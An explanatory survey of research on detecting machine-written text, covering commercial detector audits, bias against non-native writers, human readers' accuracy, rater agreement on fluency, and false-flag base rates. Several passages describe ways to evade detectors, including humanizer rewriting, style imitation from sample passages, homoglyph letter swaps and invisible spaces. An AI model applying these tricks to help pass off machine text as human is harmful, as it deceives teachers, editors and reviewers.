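A threshold of 0.5 means something different for each product, so comparing detectors at equal thresholds isn't quite fair. Jabarian and Imas instead propose a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate the user will accept, say 0.5%, given how harmful a false accusation would be. Each detector then runs at the lowest threshold that stays within the cap. Dugan and colleagues similarly compared open detectors at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%.

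| Detector | Machine texts missed, 0.5% cap | Machine texts missed, 1% cap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram missed less machine text under the cap on false positives than at a threshold of 0.5. It had flagged no human texts at 0.5, so there was room under the cap to lower the threshold and catch more machine text.

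GPTZero's collapse is less serious than it looks. Its false-positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that almost all its scores were close to 0 or 1. About 14 human texts evidently received the top score, so GPTZero could reduce its false positives only by flagging nothing. The cap allowed about ten false positives. The difference of four texts could easily be due to chance, and GPTZero might have met the cap on another sample.

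Jabarian and Imas also tried capping false flags at 0.01%, but their collection is too small to test that cap, because one false flag among 1,992 texts is already a rate of 0.05%.

### Very short texts and "humanizers"

About 8% of the passages had fewer than 50 words. Among these, Pangram flagged at most 2.5% of the human texts in any genre as machine-written, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. Originality.ai rejected some of them as too short, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this comparison. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the machine-written restaurant reviews and 44% of the news passages, though the percentages imply only nine news passages per model. Some of the machine texts were poor imitations. One printed example, in which Claude Sonnet 4 refuses to write a joke it considered hurtful, would be easy to recognize as a chatbot's.

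Jabarian and Imas also ran every machine text through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to escape detection. Pangram missed 0% to 5% of the rewritten texts, Originality.ai 2% to 21% and GPTZero 26% to 77%, depending on the genre and the model.

The rewriting can damage the text. One humanized news story about training for state legislators gives the purpose as "not to train up, but to show whose lives were to be accepted". It also attributes the bill's failure to a court case that the original doesn't mention. People who use such a tool may avoid a detector but hand in text that a careful reader would question.

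### Imitating a particular author

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, tested newer versions of the same three products on text from newer models. The human-written texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. A coding agent collected them from archived copies from before 2022.

For each imitation, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro read five passages by one author and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. The same model then wrote a second piece on that subject from a plain request such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted texts.

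| Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain requests missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

All three products caught nearly everything a model wrote from a plain request, but they missed a good deal of text when the model was given a few sample passages to imitate. A student could do the same without special software by pasting in five old essays. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, perhaps because papers follow conventions that a model can copy from a few examples. The products missed only 1% to 5% of imitated fiction.

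Miss rates also varied with the model that wrote the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only 4 of Claude's. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "Mixed", meaning part human and part machine, which Epoch AI counted as a miss. Counting "Mixed" as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate across the imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

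Originality.ai performed differently in the two audits. In 2025, at its middle threshold, it missed 16% of GPT-4.1's texts and 37% of Claude Opus 4's but flagged almost no human writing. In 2026, it missed almost no text generated from plain prompts but flagged 16 of 165 passages of human fiction. The company may have made its detector stricter in between, but the texts and models also changed, so the audits can't show whether it did.

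### What zero errors can show

Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, but this doesn't mean that they never flag human writing. If a detector's true false-positive rate is p, and the texts are independent, the chance of no errors in n texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is conventionally the one at which such a result would happen only 5% of the time:

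$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 495 texts this gives about 0.6%. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5% would still get a perfect score on such a test about one time in twelve.

Results from smaller tests are consistent with much higher false positive rates. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, cites a study of 160 student assignments that found no false positives. The smallest test, in the Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), used ten of the Guild's own articles, all from 2022 or earlier.

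| Human texts, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% |
| 160 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 495 | 0.6% |

The Guild submitted the articles to five products and recorded the percentage of each article that each product rated as machine-written. Pangram gave 0% every time, Originality.ai never went above 1%, and Grammarly never went above 9%. ZeroGPT's scores ranged from 5% to 76%, including 66% for an obituary of the writer Joan Didion. Sidekicker.ai gave every article at least 71%.

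A test of ten articles can expose a detector as bad as Sidekicker.ai, but it can't show that another detector is safe. Originality.ai did almost perfectly in the Guild's test, yet it flagged 19 of Epoch AI's 495 passages. A detector with that error rate would flag none of ten articles about two times in three. The Guild also submitted no machine-generated text, so a program that labeled every article human would have ranked first.

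Even the 0.6% limit depends on the passages being independent, and those in Epoch AI's sample aren't fully so. Each author contributed five passages, and a detector that misjudges one may well misjudge the others. If it were always right or wrong about all five together, the test would amount to only 99 independent cases and the limit would rise to about 3%. The correct limit is probably between 0.6% and 3%.

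### Well-known authors and ordinary applicants

Calculations of this kind don't cover writers unlike those in the sample. Epoch AI chose authors who write for a living or publish research, and many have a distinctive style. Their work has been online for years, so a company may have used some of it as examples of human writing when training its detector. A student's essay is usually plainer and was not in the detector's training data.

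Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on a more ordinary sample, essays from applicants to an American master's programme in public policy. The sample includes three years of essays from before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and the ranges below cover those years. Applicants submitted about five essays of 250 to 500 words each.

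| Verdict counted as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

The strict verdicts support the low rates in the other audits. But an admissions office that also acted on "Mixed" would have suspected up to 12% of innocent applicants in one of those years. Neither product returned "Mixed" for any of Epoch AI's human passages, so results for established authors may not apply to everyone else. An applicant who submits five essays has five chances of a false flag, so the rate per person is several times the rate per essay.

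### The 2023 finding on non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfairness comes from a 2023 test of seven early detectors by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford. They used 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, who later retested the essays, note in *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) that the TOEFL writers were Chinese students. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 97.8%, according to Tech & Learning's *AI Detectors Discriminate Against Non-Native Speakers, Says Stanford Research*.

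Liang's co-author James Zou explained the proposed mechanism to Education Week (2023). People still learning English tend to use common words, which gives their writing low perplexity, and the detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of machine-generated text. An experiment described in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), supports this. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though ChatGPT had partly written them. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more.

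The TOEFL writers were also older than the other group and wrote for a different test, so first language was not the only difference between them. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian text, argues that some differences between groups may come from the conditions in which people write. A rigid exam format can make anyone's essay look more like a machine's. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported that its own detector's false positives differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

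### Retests of non-native writing

Al Ali and colleagues ran the same TOEFL and American essays through Plagramme, a commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL error rate is well below the 2023 average but still high.

Low perplexity doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The TOEFL essays had lower perplexity, about 12 compared with 20 under a small Llama model, but within each group Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with perplexity. In Czech, non-native essays had higher perplexity than native ones, probably because the language has many word endings to get wrong and each mistake raises perplexity. Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native Czech essays and 1% of a comparable native group, a difference that could be due to chance.

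Isley and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPTZero and Pangram and found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This is the best evidence that current products can avoid the bias, though applicants to a competitive master's programme in English probably write the language better than most learners.

Results for open detectors are much more mixed. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 systems on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Most systems were more likely to flag essays by English learners, but the effect was usually small after the researchers controlled for essay length, perplexity and the students' backgrounds. More accurate detectors tended to be less biased.

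Stowe and colleagues found that seven systems flagged non-White English learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for White English learners. They conclude that race matters as well as language. But the sample had 9,443 essays by non-White learners and only 1,221 by White learners, and a gap of the same size is less likely to be statistically significant in a smaller group.

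A small gap in average scores can become a larger gap in errors at a detector's default threshold. Desklib, an open classifier, was the most accurate system in that test and gave English learners almost the same average scores as other students. But *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested it at its default threshold on essays from one of the same collections, and it correctly classified 85% of the essays by fluent English speakers as human-written, but only 77% of those by learners.

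In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared academic manuscripts by non-native writers with versions that native speakers had edited by hand. The table covers some of the 13 open detectors they used and shows how many manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 each one flagged.

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
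| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Average log-probability | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Editing made MAGE less likely to flag the manuscripts as machine text and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to, so the detectors don't share a bias against imperfect English. The very high flagging rates don't prove a bias against non-native writers, because Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison. RoBERTa flagged nearly as much of the ordinary English prose that Jabarian and Imas submitted, so it would wrongly flag most writers, native or not.

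The 2023 result therefore no longer describes detectors in general, but Plagramme and several open systems still have the problem. Strong results in English may not carry over to other languages. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.ai flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles.

### Perplexity-based and trained products

The audits don't show that detectors trained on labelled text are consistently fairer and more accurate than those that rely on perplexity, although the mechanism that Liang and colleagues proposed suggests they should be. Epoch AI describes Pangram and Originality.ai as trained classifiers and says that GPTZero relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text. But GPTZero performed almost exactly like Pangram, while Originality.ai produced all the false positives.

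GPTZero may no longer depend much on perplexity. Basu and colleagues group it with detectors trained on labelled human and machine text. It also produced no false positives in 495 passages and missed only 2 of 297 machine texts, which a plain perplexity threshold would be unlikely to do. Because the product is private, outsiders can't confirm how much it relies on perplexity.

Pangram's builders repeatedly retrain it on human texts that it wrongly flags, which probably explains its low false-positive rate better than its being a trained classifier. Training alone can teach a classifier strange rules. Al Ali and colleagues trained a Czech classifier that flagged 28% of native children's essays. It flagged 58% after they replaced non-breaking spaces, which are invisible formatting characters, with ordinary spaces. The classifier had apparently learned to treat rare characters as a sign of a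 human writer.

Two detectors with excellent audit results can still disagree about text outside those audits. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports running GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had classified as machine-written and 500 it had classified as human-written. GPTZero classified 108 of the first 500 as human-written and 10 of the second 500 as machine-written or mixed.

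GPTZero and Pangram gave different results for about 22% of the articles that Pangram flagged. Nobody knows who wrote those articles, so either product could be wrong. By comparison, GPTZero missed under 3% of machine text at fixed thresholds in the audit by Jabarian and Imas. Journalists may have edited many of the flagged articles after a model drafted them, which would make them harder to classify than the unedited machine text in most audits.

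### Sponsors and versions

Several testers had links to companies with an interest in the result. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access, and Plagramme gave Al Ali and colleagues access to a normally private service. Pangram's chief executive co-wrote the newspaper study. Basu and colleagues work for the company that owns Grammarly, which has its own detector. The editing firm Wordvice provided the manuscripts and one of the co-authors for Park and colleagues' study. The Authors Guild represents writers, who have the most to lose from false positives.

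Jabarian and Imas declared no conflict of interest. Jabarian received funding from two University of Chicago programmes and from Google Cloud. Google makes one of the models they tested but none of the detectors. Epoch AI names no sponsor and has published its data. Free access is a minor concern when the company has never seen the texts, as with the admissions essays, because it can't prepare for them. Free access would matter more if companies could choose which results appear.

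Companies update their detectors without telling customers. The newspaper study used version 2 of Pangram, Isley and colleagues used version 3.1, and Epoch AI used version 3.3.2. An update can lower one error rate and raise another, and customers can't see this from their scores. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits, like regulators' stress tests of banks, so that users can reset their thresholds when a detector changes.

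## Experiments with human readers

Detectors would matter less if people could recognize machine text themselves. Researchers have tested this many times by mixing human and machine texts and asking readers who wrote each one. They also ask readers to rate how well a text reads, and often use the ratings to check automatic scores. Researchers can mark answers about authorship right or wrong because they know where each text came from, but they can only check how far readers agree about fluency, since it has no standard apart from what readers think.

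### Early readers did no better than guessing

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers to judge whether each of five texts was written by a person or a machine. The texts were stories, local news and recipes of a little over 100 words, written by people, GPT-2 or GPT-3. Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3; guessing would give 50%. They called their answer "definitely" right about half the time in both tests, even though they did no better than chance with GPT-3.

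Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the explanations from readers in the GPT-3 test. Of the reasons given, 47% concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. Some readers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person and others as a sign of a machine.

Another 1,170 people received brief training before judging the GPT-3 texts. Accuracy was 52% after written advice, 53% after practice on pairs of texts, and 55% after practice on three single texts with explained answers. Only the last improvement was statistically significant, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

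In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments with 4,600 people on self-descriptions from job, dating and home-rental profiles. In the three main experiments, readers judged correctly whether a person or an AI had written the text 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy stayed below 52% even when the researchers paid for correct answers or told readers after each profile whether they were right.

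The readers agreed with one another slightly more than expected by chance, which suggests that they shared some wrong ideas. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspect a machine with the features that machine-written profiles actually had.

| Feature of the profile | Change in odds that readers called it machine-written | Change in odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---:|---:|
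| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% |
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |

Readers also took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of machine writing, although people had written most of the profiles that contained them. They associated the word "I" and mentions of family with human writers, but these were about as common in machine profiles as in human ones.

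A separate group of 1,300 crowd workers marked profiles as nonsensical, ungrammatical or repetitive, without judging who wrote them. Jakesch and colleagues classified a profile as machine-written if at least a third of these raters found it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers who judged authorship directly. Readers evidently noticed some useful signs but gave too much weight to useless ones. The rule would probably do worse today, since current models seldom write nonsense in short profiles.

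When the researchers selected machine-written profiles for features that readers wrongly took as signs of human writing, readers called 65.7% of them human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

### Readers who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers who could detect machine-generated text very well. They hired nine freelancers and collected 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

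Four of the freelancers did not use language models for writing. On the first 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the machine texts and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The other five often used models for writing, and on the same articles they flagged 93% of the machine texts and 3% of the human ones. Russell and colleagues call these five "experts", though they had no training and never learned which answers were wrong. The experts then read all 300 articles. For the last 60, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues the experts had listed.

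| Reader | Machine articles caught | Human articles flagged | Disguised o1-pro articles caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% |
| Expert 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% |
| Expert 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Expert 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |

The majority of readers misjudged one of the 300 articles, which was written by o1-pro. Much of that accuracy comes from voting. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. Voting hardly helps if each reader is right only 52% of the time, because the majority is then right only about 54% of the time.

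A teacher who reads an essay alone is comparable to a single expert, not to the majority vote, and the second expert flagged one in eight human-written articles. The majority flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2%, by the same calculation that applies to commercial detectors. Professional journalists wrote and edited these articles, so the result is weak evidence of how often experts would wrongly flag student essays.

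The experts explained every decision. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24%, quotations in 22% and clarity in 20%. Typical clues were words like "vibrant" and "crucial", lists of exactly three things, vaguely optimistic endings, and quotations that sounded like the rest of the article. One expert watched for names, and 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone named Emily or Sarah.

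The non-experts suspected any fancy word, while the experts knew which words the models overused. The non-experts also expected people to write more correct grammar than machines, though the reverse is true. But the experts' clues could mislead them too. When they wrongly flagged a human article, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, usually because a journalist had used a word like "delve". The third expert took slang and contractions as signs of human writing, but o1-pro used plenty of both.

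### Results by reader, genre and model

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognize machine-made text, images or voices. In 17 of them, the researchers concluded that people weren't reliably better than chance. Results on text varied widely.

| Readers | Text | Number of readers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hungarian-speaking adults | Stories | 576 | 66% |
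| Online consumers | Restaurant reviews | 151 | 53% |
| Trainee teachers | School essays | 60 | 50% |
| Oral surgeons | Research manuscripts | 20 | 54% |
| Language instructors | Translations into Arabic | 20 | 28% |
| Medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 17 | 56% |
| Physical therapy admissions raters | Personal statements | 2 | 97% and 99% |

Surgeons did little better than consumers, so knowing the subject evidently isn't enough. Readers can do much better when they expect a machine. In one study of conversations, participants who knew their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know, but only 21 people took part.

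The two sets of admissions readers judged texts in the same genre but got very different results. Ramos doesn't list the model and prompt used for each text, so the difference may come from the machine-generated writing as well as from the readers' skill.

The review probably makes readers look less accurate than they are. Ramos calculates the uncertainty of each result from the number of readers and ignores how many texts each reader judged. For the 20 surgeons, this gives a range from about 33% to 73%. The same method can't distinguish the two physical therapy raters from guessers, even though they were almost never wrong. The search also covered only one database and missed the study by Russell and colleagues.

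Readers' accuracy also depends on the model, and users can change how it writes. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, trained GPT-4o further on 2,000 tweets. The original model's tweets contained far more emojis than people's, but the retrained model used about as many as people. Crowd workers were right only 54% of the time about the retrained model's tweets. Retraining cost at most $26 for each of the four models in the study.

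### Does experience explain the conflict?

Russell and colleagues provide the best evidence that it does. Both of their groups read the same articles, so length, genre and model can't explain the gap between the groups. They first tested five people, one of whom was nearly perfect, and then recruited four more with similar habits. The first expert's score partly reflects selection, but the other four were a fair, though small, test of the idea, and all of them did well in the first round.

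In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words each. In each pair, a person wrote one passage and GPT-4o wrote the other. People who used AI often were no more accurate at telling the two apart than people who rarely used it.

Feedback improved readers' accuracy. Those who learned the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for those who didn't. Readers without feedback tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the human passage was the easier one, compared with about three times as high for readers with feedback. Readers without feedback were also wrong more than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating.

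The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Milička and colleagues asked how often people used AI for anything, whereas the experts in the other study used it specifically for writing. Some of the non-experts in that study also used language models, but not for writing. The Czech passages were also much shorter than the articles, so they had less room for stock phrases and formulaic endings.

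Newer models may also have habits that are easier to learn. Feedback helped readers of GPT-4o's text but not the readers in the profile experiments, who saw text from older models. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared 120 essays by four versions of ChatGPT with 240 by people. ChatGPT's essays differed from the human ones on all six measures of vocabulary, including how many different words a text uses and how far apart repeated words are. Essays by the two newest versions were the least like the human ones.

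Readers' experience with machine prose therefore probably explains much of the conflict, and text length and the choice of model probably explain some of the rest. A larger study could check this by recruiting people according to how much they write with chatbots and giving them both short and long texts.

In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people judge news passages. Those who said they were familiar with fake news were more often right about whether a person or a machine had written them. But machines had written about 98% of the passages, so anyone inclined to answer "machine" would have looked accurate. The imbalance also weakens the paper's main finding, that readers gave human and machine passages similar scores, because very few of the passages were human.

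### How far raters agree about fluency

Raters can agree more about fluency than about authorship. In *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a benchmark of Hindi text, agreement was 0.72 for fluency and 0.54 for who wrote the text. The measure was Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for groups of raters. Other studies report much less agreement on fluency, partly because of how kappa works:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

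Suppose two raters sort 100 texts into fluent and not fluent, and they agree on 92. If each rater calls 50 texts fluent, they would agree on half by chance, and kappa is 0.84. If each calls 95 texts fluent, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa is only 0.16. Ratings of a model that writes well most of the time therefore tend to have low kappas, even when the raters seldom disagree.

In *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025), two people rated the fluency of 100 translations from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 4.6. They gave the same rating 71% of the time, but their kappa was 0.57, which the paper attributes to the rarity of low ratings.

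Raw agreement can make raters look more consistent than they are. *CoPiT* (2026), a paper on translating Mongolian, reports a Krippendorff's alpha for fluency of 0.26 in English, 0.27 in Korean and 0.64 in Russian. It also reports that 73% to 81% of the paired ratings were identical or one point apart. But two people choosing marks from 1 to 5 at random would come that close 52% of the time, so the English raters' 73% shows only modest agreement.

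### Crowd workers, trained raters and scales

Crowd workers and experts can each agree among themselves but not with each other. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), five experts and 50 other participants judged the quality of paraphrases. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 among the experts and 0.79 among the others, but only 0.41 between the two groups. The crowd workers agreed with one another more than the experts did, so high agreement within a group doesn't show that its standard is better.

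Researchers can train raters to apply the same standard. For *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), five Norwegian master's students practised on ten examples and discussed their disagreements before comparing the real responses. The instructions were to ignore accuracy, completeness and length. In most of its 47 languages, *MENLO* (2025) checked outside contractors' ratings against those of a trained expert. Such training makes ratings follow the guidelines more closely, but ordinary readers may judge good writing differently.

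The wording of a scale also affects the score. On the five-point scale in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), a clear text with some errors gets a 3, the midpoint. On the ten-point scale in *SGM* (2025), an understandable text with noticeable problems can get from 4 to 7, a third to two thirds of the way up the scale.

Any text in the wrong language also scores 1 on the five-point scale, however well it reads. A model that answered half of its Hindi prompts in perfect Hindi and half in perfect English would average 3, the same as a model that made a few mistakes in every Hindi answer. An evaluator would need the individual scores to tell the two models apart.

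Short excerpts can also change scores, as they probably did for Franca and Tong's raters. Tiredness can change them too. Loth and colleagues found that readers improved over their first 15 to 20 passages and got worse after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake.

### Measuring "slop"

Machine text can be grammatical and still annoy readers, who often call it "slop". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) collected definitions of the term from 19 people in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy. They reduced the definitions to seven kinds of fault: low information density, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, poor structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone.

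Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, said whether each text was slop, and marked the faulty passages. They called roughly a third of the texts slop, but their agreement about which ones was close to chance. Kappa for the three pairs of editors was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The editors agreed much better about where the faults were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with passages that the other had marked. Their measured agreement on the kind of fault depends on the statistic. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare labels than kappa, was 0.75 for factual errors and 0.73 for bias, but only 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure. Kappa was below 0.2 for all seven kinds of fault.

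The more faults the editors marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop. In news articles, which averaged 871 words, the faults that best predicted the label were incoherence, tone, low density, irrelevance and bias. In the answers, which averaged 55 words, they were factual errors and poor structure. This difference may be due to length, since a short answer has little room for padding, or to readers wanting different things from an answer and an article.

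Automatic methods did badly. The best simple classifier, which used only measurements of sentence structure, had an AUROC of 0.68. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the editors' full guide but labelled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero. The low agreement alone is weak evidence against the models, because the editors' agreement with one another was also close to zero and no judge could have matched all three. The models' failure to flag more than a few texts is stronger evidence.

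### Does polish hide errors?

Readers who concentrate on form may miss false statements in a well-written text. The crowd workers who judged GPT-3's writing gave nearly twice as many reasons about form as about content. Practice with explained examples raised the share of reasons about content from 25% to 50%, so readers can quickly learn to pay more attention to content.

In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged separately whether a text was true and who wrote it. They recognized 75.1% of false machine-written texts as false. They correctly attributed 58.6% of these false texts to a machine, but only 44.6% of the true ones. Readers may treat falsehood as a sign of machine writing and so mistake accurate machine-written texts for human ones.

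Polished prose may also sway people who assess applicants and manuscripts. Ramos notes that in several studies, reviewers rated machine-written personal statements and research papers above human-written ones, and argues that good prose shouldn't count as evidence of an applicant's ability.

These findings make it plausible that readers miss more errors in polished text, but they don't measure the effect. A direct test would put the same false statement into a polished text and a clumsy one, and count how many readers noticed it in each. The slop study suggests that noticing errors also depends on the reader's task. Copy-editors whose job was to mark factual errors all noticed that a quotation was wrongly attributed to a climate scientist. Someone rating only fluency would have had no reason to check the attribution.

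### What a human rating can serve as ground truth for

Human ratings are the right standard for how a text reads to people like the raters, because readers' reactions are what fluency means. A single rating is often too noisy to settle the matter, but an average can be much better. If one rater's marks have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

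If we take the English raters' alpha of 0.26 as a rough value for r, the average of six raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.68. The formula assumes that raters differ only by chance. If experts and crowd workers have different standards, more ratings only give a more precise average of the two standards. Ratings are therefore safest for comparing whole systems or for checking an automatic score over many texts, as Macocco and colleagues did with their judge of steered text.

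A low fluency rating doesn't prove that a text is damaged, so an evaluator who wants to count damaged texts has to ask raters about damage.

Ratings can't establish who wrote a text, even when raters agree. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two people judged whether participants in an online survey had used a language model, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.72. They suspected six participants who had passed the main automatic checks and accepted eleven whom the checks had flagged. Without a record of what the participants did, the ratings and checks can't establish which was right. Drafts, chatbot logs or a date before such models existed are much better evidence.

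In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), judges made 1,999 comparisons, each time choosing which of two opinion pieces a human had written. The writers of both pieces had used a chatbot, and most had copied its text almost word for word. Because judges had to call one piece human, using their choices as labels would have recorded chatbot-assisted text as human every time. In 54% of comparisons, the judges chose the piece by a writer whom the researcher had warned about a detector.

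Complaints from the public are also unreliable as labels. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, found suspicions of machine authorship in 4.4% of 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books, and in 35% of those about books on generative AI. Some reviewers had evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing, so a detector trained on such complaints would partly learn to recognize books that people dislike.

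## Detectors in schools, publishing and estimates of machine text online

A teacher or editor who suspects that a text is machine-written usually has no drafts or chatbot logs to look at, so a detector is often the quickest check. The chance that a flag is wrong depends partly on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among those checked. Researchers choose the base rate when they build a benchmark, but nobody knows what it is in a school or at a magazine.

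### How often a flag is wrong

Suppose two colleges each run 10,000 essays through the same detector, which flags 1% of human-written essays and 90% of machine-written ones. Machine-written essays make up 10% of the total at College A and 1% at College B.

| | Machine-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| College A | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
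| College B | 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |

If staff at College B treated every flag as proof, they would accuse more innocent students than guilty ones. With π for the base rate, s for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the share of wrong flags is

$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi) + s\pi}$$

College B could use a stricter threshold. At the rates Cui and colleagues measured for NormDetect (55.5% detection and about 0.1% false positives), it would correctly flag about 55 machine-written essays and wrongly flag about 10 human-written ones, so only 15% of its flags would be wrong. But it would miss about 45 machine-written essays instead of 10.

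If students learn to evade the detector, the detection rate falls while the false-positive rate stays the same, so a larger share of the flags is wrong. At College B, halving the detection rate to 45% would raise that share from 52% to 69%.

Some tricks for evading detectors are easy. Cui and colleagues tested texts in which identical-looking Cyrillic or Greek letters replaced Latin ones, and others with invisible spaces between characters. A reader sees no change, but the scoring models split the text into many more tokens. The detection rate of Binoculars fell from 75.5% to 4.2% with the swapped letters and to 2.0% with the invisible spaces. Cleaning up the characters before scoring raised the rates to 56.3% and 62.0%, with no extra false flags among 7,521 human texts. But cleaning can't undo changes in wording, and Binoculars detected only 14.5% of machine texts after some words were replaced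 with synonyms.

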